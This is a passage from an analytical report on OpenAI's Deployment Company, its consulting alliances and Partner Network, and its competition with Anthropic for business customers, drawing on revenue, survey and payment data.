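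The outside investors got unusual terms. Quartz (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had committed to a 17.5% annual return for them over five years, and Axios added in May that their profits are capped. On $4 billion, that return is $700 million a year. If the company has 500 engineers, each would have to bring in $1.4 million of profit a year to cover it, compared with Accenture's operating profit of about $15,000 per employee.

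The Deployment Company therefore has to become much larger, or OpenAI has to make up the difference. OpenAI might accept that cost, because clients keep paying it for the models the engineers install. A consulting firm has no such second income and would struggle to match a subsidised price. But the guarantee could also push the Deployment Company to charge as much as it can, which would make it easy for the consultants to undercut it.

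### Where the work overlaps

| Work | OpenAI Deployment Company | The four consulting firms |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where AI would pay off | First step of a typical engagement | All four, led by McKinsey and BCG |
| Redesigning workflows | A few at a time | All four |
| Building agents and connecting them to the client's systems | Yes | All four, led by Accenture and Capgemini |
| Getting a whole workforce to change how it works | Alongside the consultancies | McKinsey, BCG and Accenture |
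| Running the systems for years | Not part of the engagement OpenAI described | Accenture and Capgemini |

The overlap is largest in the first three kinds of work. OpenAI wrote that the Deployment Company would work "closely with and alongside" the Frontier Alliance firms on adoption and change management, which suggests it wants to leave much of the organisational work to them. But it also wrote that its private equity investors have deep experience of change management in the companies they own.

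Dresser told Reuters in February that OpenAI did not want to be the one doing the work, which is hard to reconcile with a company whose engineers do exactly that. If the engineers build a system, hand it over and leave, that would still fit her hope that customers become self-sufficient. But OpenAI also promises systems that improve as new models arrive, which gives clients a reason to keep the engineers or call them back. The Financial Times was already reporting on the plan in April, less than two months after Dresser spoke.

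Axios interpreted the investment by McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company in two ways. The generous interpretation is that the firms will learn more about OpenAI's abilities and plans and can pass this on to clients. The cynical one is that OpenAI persuaded them to "help fund their own disintermediation", meaning they are funding a company that will let clients do without them. Both may be true. As investors, the firms at least get a share of the profit from work they lose to the company, though OpenAI did not say how much each firm invested.

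OpenAI named only 15 of the 19 investors, and BCG and Accenture are not among them. Either could be one of the other four, but a firm that had invested would have little reason to hide it.

Frontier's forward-deployed engineers now come from the Deployment Company, which McKinsey and Capgemini partly own. This is awkward for BCG and Accenture, whose teams may share clients with those engineers. McKinsey has a conflict of interest when a client asks it whether to hire the Deployment Company, because McKinsey is a shareholder.

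The consultancies may also end up teaching their competitor. OpenAI expects the partnership to help it learn which solutions work and bring them to more organisations, and that kind of experience is a large part of what consultancies sell.

For now the Deployment Company is too small to replace the consultants. Working in teams of one to five, 500 engineers could serve 100 to 500 clients at a time, far fewer than the more than 2,000 businesses its investment and consulting partners sponsor. It can still take some of the consultants' best projects, because a company with more demand than engineers can choose the clients where AI is worth the most.

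Accenture has moved in the opposite direction, towards OpenAI's kind of engineer. 田熊 (Takuma, 2026), in *コンサルティング会社のAIへの対応は?!!*, describes its "reinvention deployed engineers", who are responsible for the business results a client gets from AI. Accenture says it will link the fees for these engineers to those results. It distinguishes them from forward-deployed engineers, whose job it defines as getting AI into use. Takuma, who has worked as an Accenture consultant, finds the idea familiar because the firm's consultants have long worked on clients' premises.

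In September, Accenture and Google Cloud announced that they would train up to 1,000 engineers to install Google's Gemini Enterprise on site. This was the fifth such deployment unit launched in 2026, according to *The AI industry's answer to weak returns is consultants* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Accenture fills all the places, the unit could be larger than the Deployment Company was in the summer.

### The OpenAI Partner Network

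OpenAI announced the Partner Network for consultancies and resellers on 14 June 2026. Partners can move up through three tiers, Select, Advanced and Elite, based on their sales, technical ability, joint selling with OpenAI and deployment experience. OpenAI also plans "specializations" in areas such as Codex, cybersecurity and agents to show clients what each partner is good at.

OpenAI put $150 million into the network and has reportedly committed up to $1.5 billion, ten times as much, to the Deployment Company, which it controls and which also has money from outside investors. The money pays for different things, since the consultancies already pay their own staff, while the Deployment Company has to hire engineers or acquire firms that employ them.

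Partners had 200 days to reach the target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026, so they would have to certify 1,500 people a day. If OpenAI spent the whole $150 million on training them, it would have $500 per person, enough for an online course and an exam but not for months of practice beside an experienced engineer. Accenture alone trained 550,000 employees in AI in 2025, according to Fortune, so the target is less ambitious than it looks. If everyone in Cognizant's OpenAI group of more than 25,000 people qualified, they would make up about a twelfth of the total.

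OpenAI is testing a program called Forward Deployed Experts, in which qualified consultants work more closely with its engineers. The program would help consultants compete with the Deployment Company more than the certificates would, so OpenAI has some reason to keep it small.

The network and later deals also made the Frontier Alliances less distinctive. IBM's *OpenAI consulting services* (2026), a page from August, describes much of what the four firms had promised in February, including a dedicated OpenAI practice and certified consultants, as well as IBM's own forward-deployed teams. IBM also agreed to put OpenAI's tools into the software platform that 130,000 of its consultants use, according to Forrester. Cognizant named its group after Frontier. The four firms kept a head start of several months, but it matters less because few companies could buy Frontier before the summer.

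OpenAI benefits from having many partners because it depends less on any one of them and they compete on price. But having many partners also gives each one less reason to invest in skills that only OpenAI's products require. Colleen Kapase, who runs the programme, told Haranas that AI specialists with 100 to 150 employees have as much of a place in it as the largest firms. Tomoro was about that size when OpenAI bought it, so OpenAI may buy a small partner that does well and make it part of the Deployment Company.

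### The conflict with business software vendors

Many business software vendors charge for each employee who uses their products. Frontier can reduce their sales even if a client keeps their software, because fewer employees may need it. If an online shop uses an agent to settle most complaints and cuts its complaints staff from 50 to 20, it may also need 30 fewer licences for its customer database.

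Kahn reported that investors sold shares in software vendors such as Salesforce and Workday in the month before the alliances because they feared that customers would prefer OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents to the vendors' own, or would write replacement software with tools such as Codex.

The consultants could lose a lot of business if they anger the vendors by promoting Frontier. Accenture earned more than 60% of its revenue, or over $44 billion, from work with its ten largest technology partners in the year to August 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a summary of the firm's results and investor call. That revenue grew 6%, slightly faster than Accenture as a whole. Revenue from eight newer AI and data partners more than doubled, though probably from a much lower level. An Accenture consultant who recommends replacing an established product may therefore put a much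 larger business at risk.

A consultancy can avoid the choice for a while by selling both. The shop keeps its customer database, and the consultancy charges to connect Frontier to it. Accenture's figures fit this pattern, since its work with the large partners kept growing while its work with AI partners grew faster. The conflict becomes serious only when a client has to choose, for example because the database vendor offers its own complaints agent.

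Vendors are making that choice more common. Accenture told investors that vendors are quickly building agents into their applications, and that clients increasingly use the leading AI models through software they already have. The shop could run an agent on OpenAI's model inside its customer database and never buy Frontier. OpenAI would still earn money from the model, but the vendor would control the agent, its permissions and the relationship with the shop.

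SAP has responded differently, by promising to cut its customers' spending on outside consultants by up to half. The four firms also work with several competing suppliers, so neither side can count on the other's loyalty.

### Is AI taking the consultants' work?

When OpenAI announced the alliances, Semafor's *OpenAI deepens consulting ties* (2026) described them as a bet that consultants can make use of AI before it "hollows out their core business". OpenAI's engineers might take projects from the firms, or clients might use AI to do work they used to pay consultants for. Shares in consulting and IT companies had fallen sharply because investors feared the second possibility, a fear Takuma considers extreme.

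Accenture's results of 1 October 2026 calmed fears that AI would disrupt its business. Revenue for the three months to August was $18.7 billion, up 6% on the year before and above Accenture's forecast range. More than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with the firm during the year. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, called AI "a tailwind for Accenture" (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). The shares rose as much as 24% that day and, according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*, closed 15.8% higher at $212.30.

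Accenture's business had changed less than its share price. Revenue in the previous quarter had also been $18.7 billion, up 5.6%, but investors focused on weak bookings and a more cautious forecast, according to *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, June 2026). Bookings are the value of newly signed contracts, and a few large deals can change them a lot. In the quarter to August, Accenture signed a record $12.8 billion of managed services contracts, which are long contracts to run systems or whole departments for a client.

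Most of the recovery in Accenture's share price also came before the results. The company bought back shares between June and August at an average of $131.89. The day before the results, the shares traded at about $183, 39% above that average.

These results are some evidence on whether AI reduces demand for consultants in general. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, Accenture, the largest of the four firms, was still growing by about 5% a year after adjusting for exchange rates. The results are almost no evidence on competition from the Deployment Company, which was still choosing its first clients a month before Accenture's financial year ended.

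Accenture's consulting revenue grew 3% last year, while its managed services revenue grew 6% and overtook consulting as the larger half of the business. The Deployment Company's projects look more like consulting, so Accenture is growing more slowly in the business where it will compete with OpenAI. For the next financial year, Accenture forecasts growth of 3% to 6%, including 2 to 2.5 percentage points from acquisitions. Without them, growth would be between 0.5% and 4%. It also expects to hire fewer people than in the past year. AI is only one possible cause of the slow growth, and Accenture also blamed lost business in the Middle East.

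Accenture is also only one of the four firms. McKinsey and BCG are private partnerships and do not publish quarterly accounts. Capgemini's strategy chief told Fortune in March that AI was not killing off consultants, but anyone in that job has a strong incentive to say so.

### Lower fees

Clients such as Bristol Myers Squibb have pressed their advisers for lower or fixed prices, and they seem to be getting them. Accenture described its prices as stable over the full year, but they were lower in many parts of the business in the last quarter. Fixed-price work, which includes fees linked to results, made up more than 65% of Accenture's bookings and was still growing.

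A fixed price lets a consulting firm keep what it saves by using AI. If Accenture charges $1 million for a project that costs it $840,000, it earns $160,000. If AI cuts the cost to $700,000, it earns $300,000. Under hourly billing, its fee would have shrunk along with the hours. The client benefits only when it negotiates the next contract and a competitor with the same tools offers to do the work for less. Accenture's operating margin rose from 15.6% to 15.8%, which means its costs have so far fallen at least as fast as its prices.

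That protects the firm's profit on each project but not its revenue, which depends on how much more work clients buy when the price falls:

1 + revenue growth = (1 + growth in work) × (1 − fall in price)

| Fall in price | Extra work needed to keep revenue level | Extra work needed for 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 110% |

Consultants can easily make up for a modest fall in prices by taking on more work. If prices fell by half, as SAP expects spending on its own installations to do, they would need twice as much work to keep the same revenue. Accenture argues that AI creates more work than its efficiencies remove. Accenture's growth over the past year supports this for the small price cuts it has seen so far, but a growing firm could still be in trouble if prices fell much faster.

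### Could both sides grow?

Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, told the Wall Street Journal that the market for AI services would eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars. TPG has invested in the Deployment Company, so he has reason to be optimistic. A $300 billion annual market would be four times Accenture's current revenue, and neither OpenAI nor any one consultancy could serve it alone. Forrester, which has no stake in the company, also thinks OpenAI needs service firms despite having its own deployment force.

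One side's work can also create work for the other. Once OpenAI's engineers have built a complaints agent for the online shop's French branch, the shop may want it in twelve other countries, which have different refund laws, payment systems and languages. A few engineers are unlikely to do all of that, but Capgemini does this kind of work routinely. The consultants benefit as long as the later work stays large. If better models can adapt the agent to each country with little help, most of the paid work will be in the first project, which OpenAI will be well placed to win.

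The clearest way to tell whether OpenAI is displacing consultants would be to compare what the Deployment Company's clients spend on consultancies with what similar companies still waiting for its engineers spend. A larger cut among the clients would mean OpenAI is taking the consultants' work, while higher spending would mean its engineers are creating work for consultants. OpenAI and its investors could collect these figures from the companies they sponsor.

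Accenture's growth without acquisitions is the best public measure of this competition. If that growth turned negative while companies were spending more on AI services, the money would be going elsewhere. It will be harder to see whether AI suppliers are displacing the software vendors, because Accenture plans to report its large technology partners and its newer AI partners as a single group, and only once a year.

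## Did the partnerships help OpenAI against Anthropic?

OpenAI signed the Frontier Alliances while it was losing ground to Anthropic among businesses. By the autumn of 2026, both companies were selling far more than in February. Anthropic led on the broadest measures of business use and spending, and OpenAI led on a few narrower ones. The evidence suggests that models and prices were the main causes of these results, and any effect of the alliances is too small to detect.

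### The contest in February 2026

As Kahn noted, Anthropic had gained much of its ground with Claude Code and, more recently, Claude Cowork. Employees could start using both without a consultant. Claude Code alone had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by February, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The Information reported in early March that Anthropic's total annualized revenue had topped $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks, so it must have been about $14 billion in mid-February. OpenAI's total was still larger, at $25 billion.

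Anthropic was probably already ahead among businesses. Quinn reported that businesses brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and 40% of OpenAI's, which works out to roughly $15 billion and $10 billion. Yet OpenAI had counted one million business customers in December, and Anthropic had 300,000. The average business customer therefore brought in about $50,000 a year for Anthropic and $10,000 for OpenAI. The customer counts are slightly older than the revenue figures, and Anthropic's accounting makes its sales look larger, but neither is likely to explain a fivefold difference.

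OpenAI had many business customers but sold little to each. In January, 35.9% of the businesses in a large American sample paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). The alliances were a sensible response, because a company that moves from chatbot licences to using agents daily will usually buy much more from its supplier.

### Anthropic has the same consultants

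BCG, McKinsey and Accenture work with Anthropic too. Accenture signed its agreement with Anthropic in December 2025, eight days after announcing a deal with OpenAI. Anthropic also has a partner programme and a services venture with private equity investors, its counterparts to the OpenAI Partner Network and the OpenAI Deployment Company.

If both suppliers use the same consultants, the consultants may enlarge the market without changing who leads it. Suppose 60 companies run agents from Anthropic and 40 run agents from OpenAI, and consultants increase both numbers by half. The totals become 90 and 60, and OpenAI's share is still 40%. If only Anthropic had consultants, the totals would be 90 and 40, and OpenAI's share would fall to 31%. On these assumptions, the alliances keep OpenAI's share nine percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, even though comparing market shares before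 and after would show no change.

OpenAI would gain share only if the consultants favoured it. They might do so if they had more people trained on its products, earned more from recommending them, or could get its engineers to join a project sooner. OpenAI promised the four firms help from its engineers and an early look at its plans, which may have given it a small advantage. But without exclusivity or sales targets, a firm that sees its clients moving to Claude has good reason to move its staff there too.

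Google's experience also suggests that consultants can do little for a supplier if clients prefer other companies' models. Google has agreements with all four firms, but its share of what companies pay to build AI models into their own software fell from 21% to 9% in the year to September, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. Most of the agreements were new or enlarged in 2026 and only a few months old by September, so they had little time to help.

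### Ramp's payment data

The best-known monthly figures come from Ramp, which provides American companies with payment cards and bill-paying software. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment to an AI supplier during the month. A $20 subscription therefore counts as much as a $20 million contract.

Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, two months after OpenAI announced the alliances, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

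| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| May | 41.0% | 39.6% | 1.4 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

The table's figures for May, July and September are calculated from the changes Ramp reported a month later. Both companies' figures rose about seven points between April and May, although OpenAI's had fallen 2.9 points the month before, so Ramp probably changed its sample or method. Only the figures from May onwards are safe to compare with one another.

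On 24 August, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic so far in the third quarter. But the complete August figures showed that Anthropic's lead in number of customers had widened slightly, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI won back about a point in September and lost it in October.

In October, the latest month reported, businesses' spending on tokens, the short pieces of text AI companies charge for, grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Both rates are far below the growth of early 2026.

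Ramp's sample is poorly suited to measuring the alliances' effect. Many of its customers are technology companies, and it misses large corporations that use other payment systems, such as American Express. Big companies also often buy AI under negotiated contracts or through a cloud provider. Among the businesses Ramp covers, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kharazian describes most of that 1% as venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Long-established companies that hire consultants such as McKinsey to reorganise their operations are unlikely to be among them.

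Customer support is among the kinds of work Frontier was built for, and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suggests that companies may be using models for customer service chatbots. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%. Ramp does not split support spending between OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kharazian expects much of this work to go to cheaper models, so even a large share of it might earn OpenAI little.

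### Surveys of agent platforms and spending

VentureBeat's August survey covered a market closer to Frontier's, because it asked companies what they use to run their agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported that of the 162 companies with a main platform, 53 (33%) chose OpenAI, 24% chose Google and 11% chose Anthropic. Of the companies that used OpenAI's tools, 69% built mainly on them, compared with 38% for Anthropic's.

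This is OpenAI's best result in any of the recent surveys, but it is weak evidence of whether the alliances helped. The survey covered OpenAI's Agents SDK and Responses API, which developers use to build agents themselves, but not Frontier. The respondents also volunteered to take part, and many came from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry.

Allowing for random error alone, OpenAI's share could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%, still well above Anthropic's. The changes between surveys are more troubling. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies do not move their agents to a new platform every month, so much of the change must come from differences in who answered.

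On 3 November, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published an estimate that companies spend $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, 7.7 times the previous year's figure. The estimate is based on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers and Menlo's own market analysis. Morning Consult ran the survey between 8 and 26 September, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*.

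Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24 billion of the coding market, up from about $1 billion. Rojas described Anthropic as well ahead but gave only the combined figure. By Menlo's estimate, Anthropic's share of what businesses pay to use models in their own software rose from 40% to 55% in a year, and OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%. OpenAI therefore gained share after February or shortly before it, but Anthropic gained almost four times as much.

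Another venture capital firm, a16z, got a different result when it surveyed large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models, although Anthropic and Google were gaining. The survey probably dates from around the start of 2026, since respondents were still making predictions about that year. a16z also cited a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic.

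a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each venture capital firm found that a company it partly owns was ahead. That invites suspicion, but the surveys differ enough in date and sample for both to be right. Large companies are also the main customers of the four consulting firms. If a16z's survey is accurate, OpenAI entered the alliances with a lead among exactly these companies, and its task there was to keep customers as much as to win them.

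### Revenue and the $100 sale

Anthropic's revenue became much easier to judge on 26 October, when it filed the prospectus for its share sale (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), or about $46 billion annualized, up from $4.7 billion in the first quarter.

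The number of businesses that bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose more than twelvefold, from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, while OpenAI was signing and training its consultants. OpenAI hoped the alliances would help it win customers of this size.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Financial Times reporting in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Fortune reported in December that it was about the same at the end of November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Businesses probably accounted for at least $25 billion of the September figure, up from $10 billion in February, since business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue by August. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about the same factor in less time, between early March and the second quarter.

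OpenAI and Anthropic count some sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20 and passes $80 to the AI company. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's $20 as a cost. OpenAI records only the $80 it receives on certain partner sales, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

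| | Full price recorded | Own share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's cut, recorded as a cost | $20 | $0 |
| Left after the partner's cut | $80 | $80 |
| Cost of running the model (assumed) | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 25% |

The profit is the same under both methods, and American accounting rules allow either. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

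This explains why newspapers reported revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI in September and $50 billion in October. The higher figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales as Anthropic would. If partners kept only a fifth of each sale, then to account for the $20 billion difference they would have to sell $100 billion a year of OpenAI's products, more than the $70 billion total. Even if all of OpenAI's sales went through partners, they would have to keep about 29% on average. Many customers pay OpenAI directly, so the partners' real share must be higher.

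The method can even decide which company looks larger. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, TNW reported in November, less than Anthropic had in the second. If OpenAI's revenue for the quarter rose in the same proportion as the annualized figure, Anthropic's method would turn $10 billion into $14 billion, more than Anthropic's second quarter. (Anthropic's own third quarter may well have been higher still.)

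Comparisons of the two companies' revenue could also understate how much the alliances help OpenAI with customers who buy through a cloud provider. A consultancy might persuade a bank to buy OpenAI's technology through Amazon's cloud, where the bank already keeps its data. If OpenAI records only its share of that sale, its revenue will rise by less than Anthropic's would after an identical sale.

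### Models, prices and discounts

New models can change customers' behavior much faster than consultants can. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach hundreds of models, use by AI agents tripled in the week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to Menlo. Agents overtook human users there in early February, after the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex but before OpenAI announced the partnerships.

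OpenAI has also benefited from such changes. Marshall reported that in the week of 7 September, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. The same month, spending on OpenAI's Astra model overtook spending on Anthropic's Fable in Ramp's data. A consulting project takes months to produce a working agent and reaches one client at a time, so it is unlikely to have caused a sudden change among thousands of developers.

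According to Kitson, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, has suggested that OpenAI improved over the summer because developers liked its latest products and because Fable's price and data storage rules put off some businesses. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days. A bank's lawyers might reject Fable for that reason alone, even if the bank's consultants recommended it.

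The average price that businesses on Ramp paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, after OpenAI and Anthropic both announced cuts. Customers would have had to use 69% more tokens to spend the same amount (1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69). A supplier that cuts its prices to win customers can therefore lose share of spending while gaining share of use, at least until those customers increase their use.

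Discounts may have helped OpenAI with larger customers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. Anthropic offers lower prices to companies that commit to a minimum level of spending for several years, but much of its revenue carries no such commitment. It warned investors in its prospectus that many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. Its lead is therefore less secure than its revenue suggests, and consultants who prefer OpenAI have a fair chance of winning those customers over.

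Anthropic's success also caused it trouble. A shortage of computing power had made its service worse by the spring, and Uber had already spent its whole 2026 AI budget on Claude, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, an item in the newsletter Data Points. Uber was also one of the first companies to adopt OpenAI's Frontier, so measures that count customers would include it for both suppliers and would not change if it moved most of its spending from one to the other.

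Coding matters more to OpenAI's competition with Anthropic than any of the work described in the February announcements. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations* estimated that coding brings in more than 70% of the two companies' combined annualized revenue. That looks high, since SemiAnalysis also put OpenAI's consumer business at about 40% of its revenue. But even at half that share, a better programming tool could earn OpenAI more than a great many agents that handle complaints. In April, OpenAI enlisted partners to install Codex, so the consultants may have some effect on coding too, although programmers have shown little need for their help.

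### What would isolate the partnerships

Ramp records whether a company paid OpenAI, and Menlo estimates how much companies spent. Neither these figures nor the revenue totals identify the customers that a consultancy brought in. The alliances could also be doing well without noticeably changing any of these numbers. Suppose each of the four firms had won 100 new clients for OpenAI by the autumn, and each client paid OpenAI $1 million a year. That would add $400 million a year, a strong result for a programme a few months old, but less than 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue and too little to distinguish from the effect of a popular model release or a round of price cuts.

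The partnerships could not have had a large early effect, because few companies could use Frontier in April, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data. Neither Anthropic's rise nor OpenAI's growth before the summer is therefore evidence of whether the partnerships worked. Any effect on Frontier sales should appear mainly from the second half of 2026, but OpenAI has not published those sales.

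It would be most useful for OpenAI to disclose its revenue from customers that the four firms introduced, separate from customers that had already chosen OpenAI and then hired a consultancy. Only the first group is clearly new business. OpenAI probably has much of this information, because it ranks members of its Partner Network partly by their sales. It would also need to report how many of the introduced customers use Frontier, and whether they still do a year later.

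Even that would not show what the customers would have done without the consultants, so OpenAI would also need a comparison group, like the one in the Belgian study of consulting. If OpenAI's share of AI spending rose from 40% to 50% at clients of the four firms, and from 40% to 46% at similar companies that hired none of them, OpenAI could credit the alliances with four of the ten points. The comparison could still mislead if, for example, companies that already preferred OpenAI were more likely to hire its partners.

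Accenture could provide a clearer test because it has trained many staff on both suppliers' products. It could publish how many clients chose OpenAI and how many chose Anthropic before and after February, counting only those that had not yet chosen a supplier when their project began. If the proportions hardly changed, the alliance probably gave OpenAI more projects without giving it an advantage over Anthropic.
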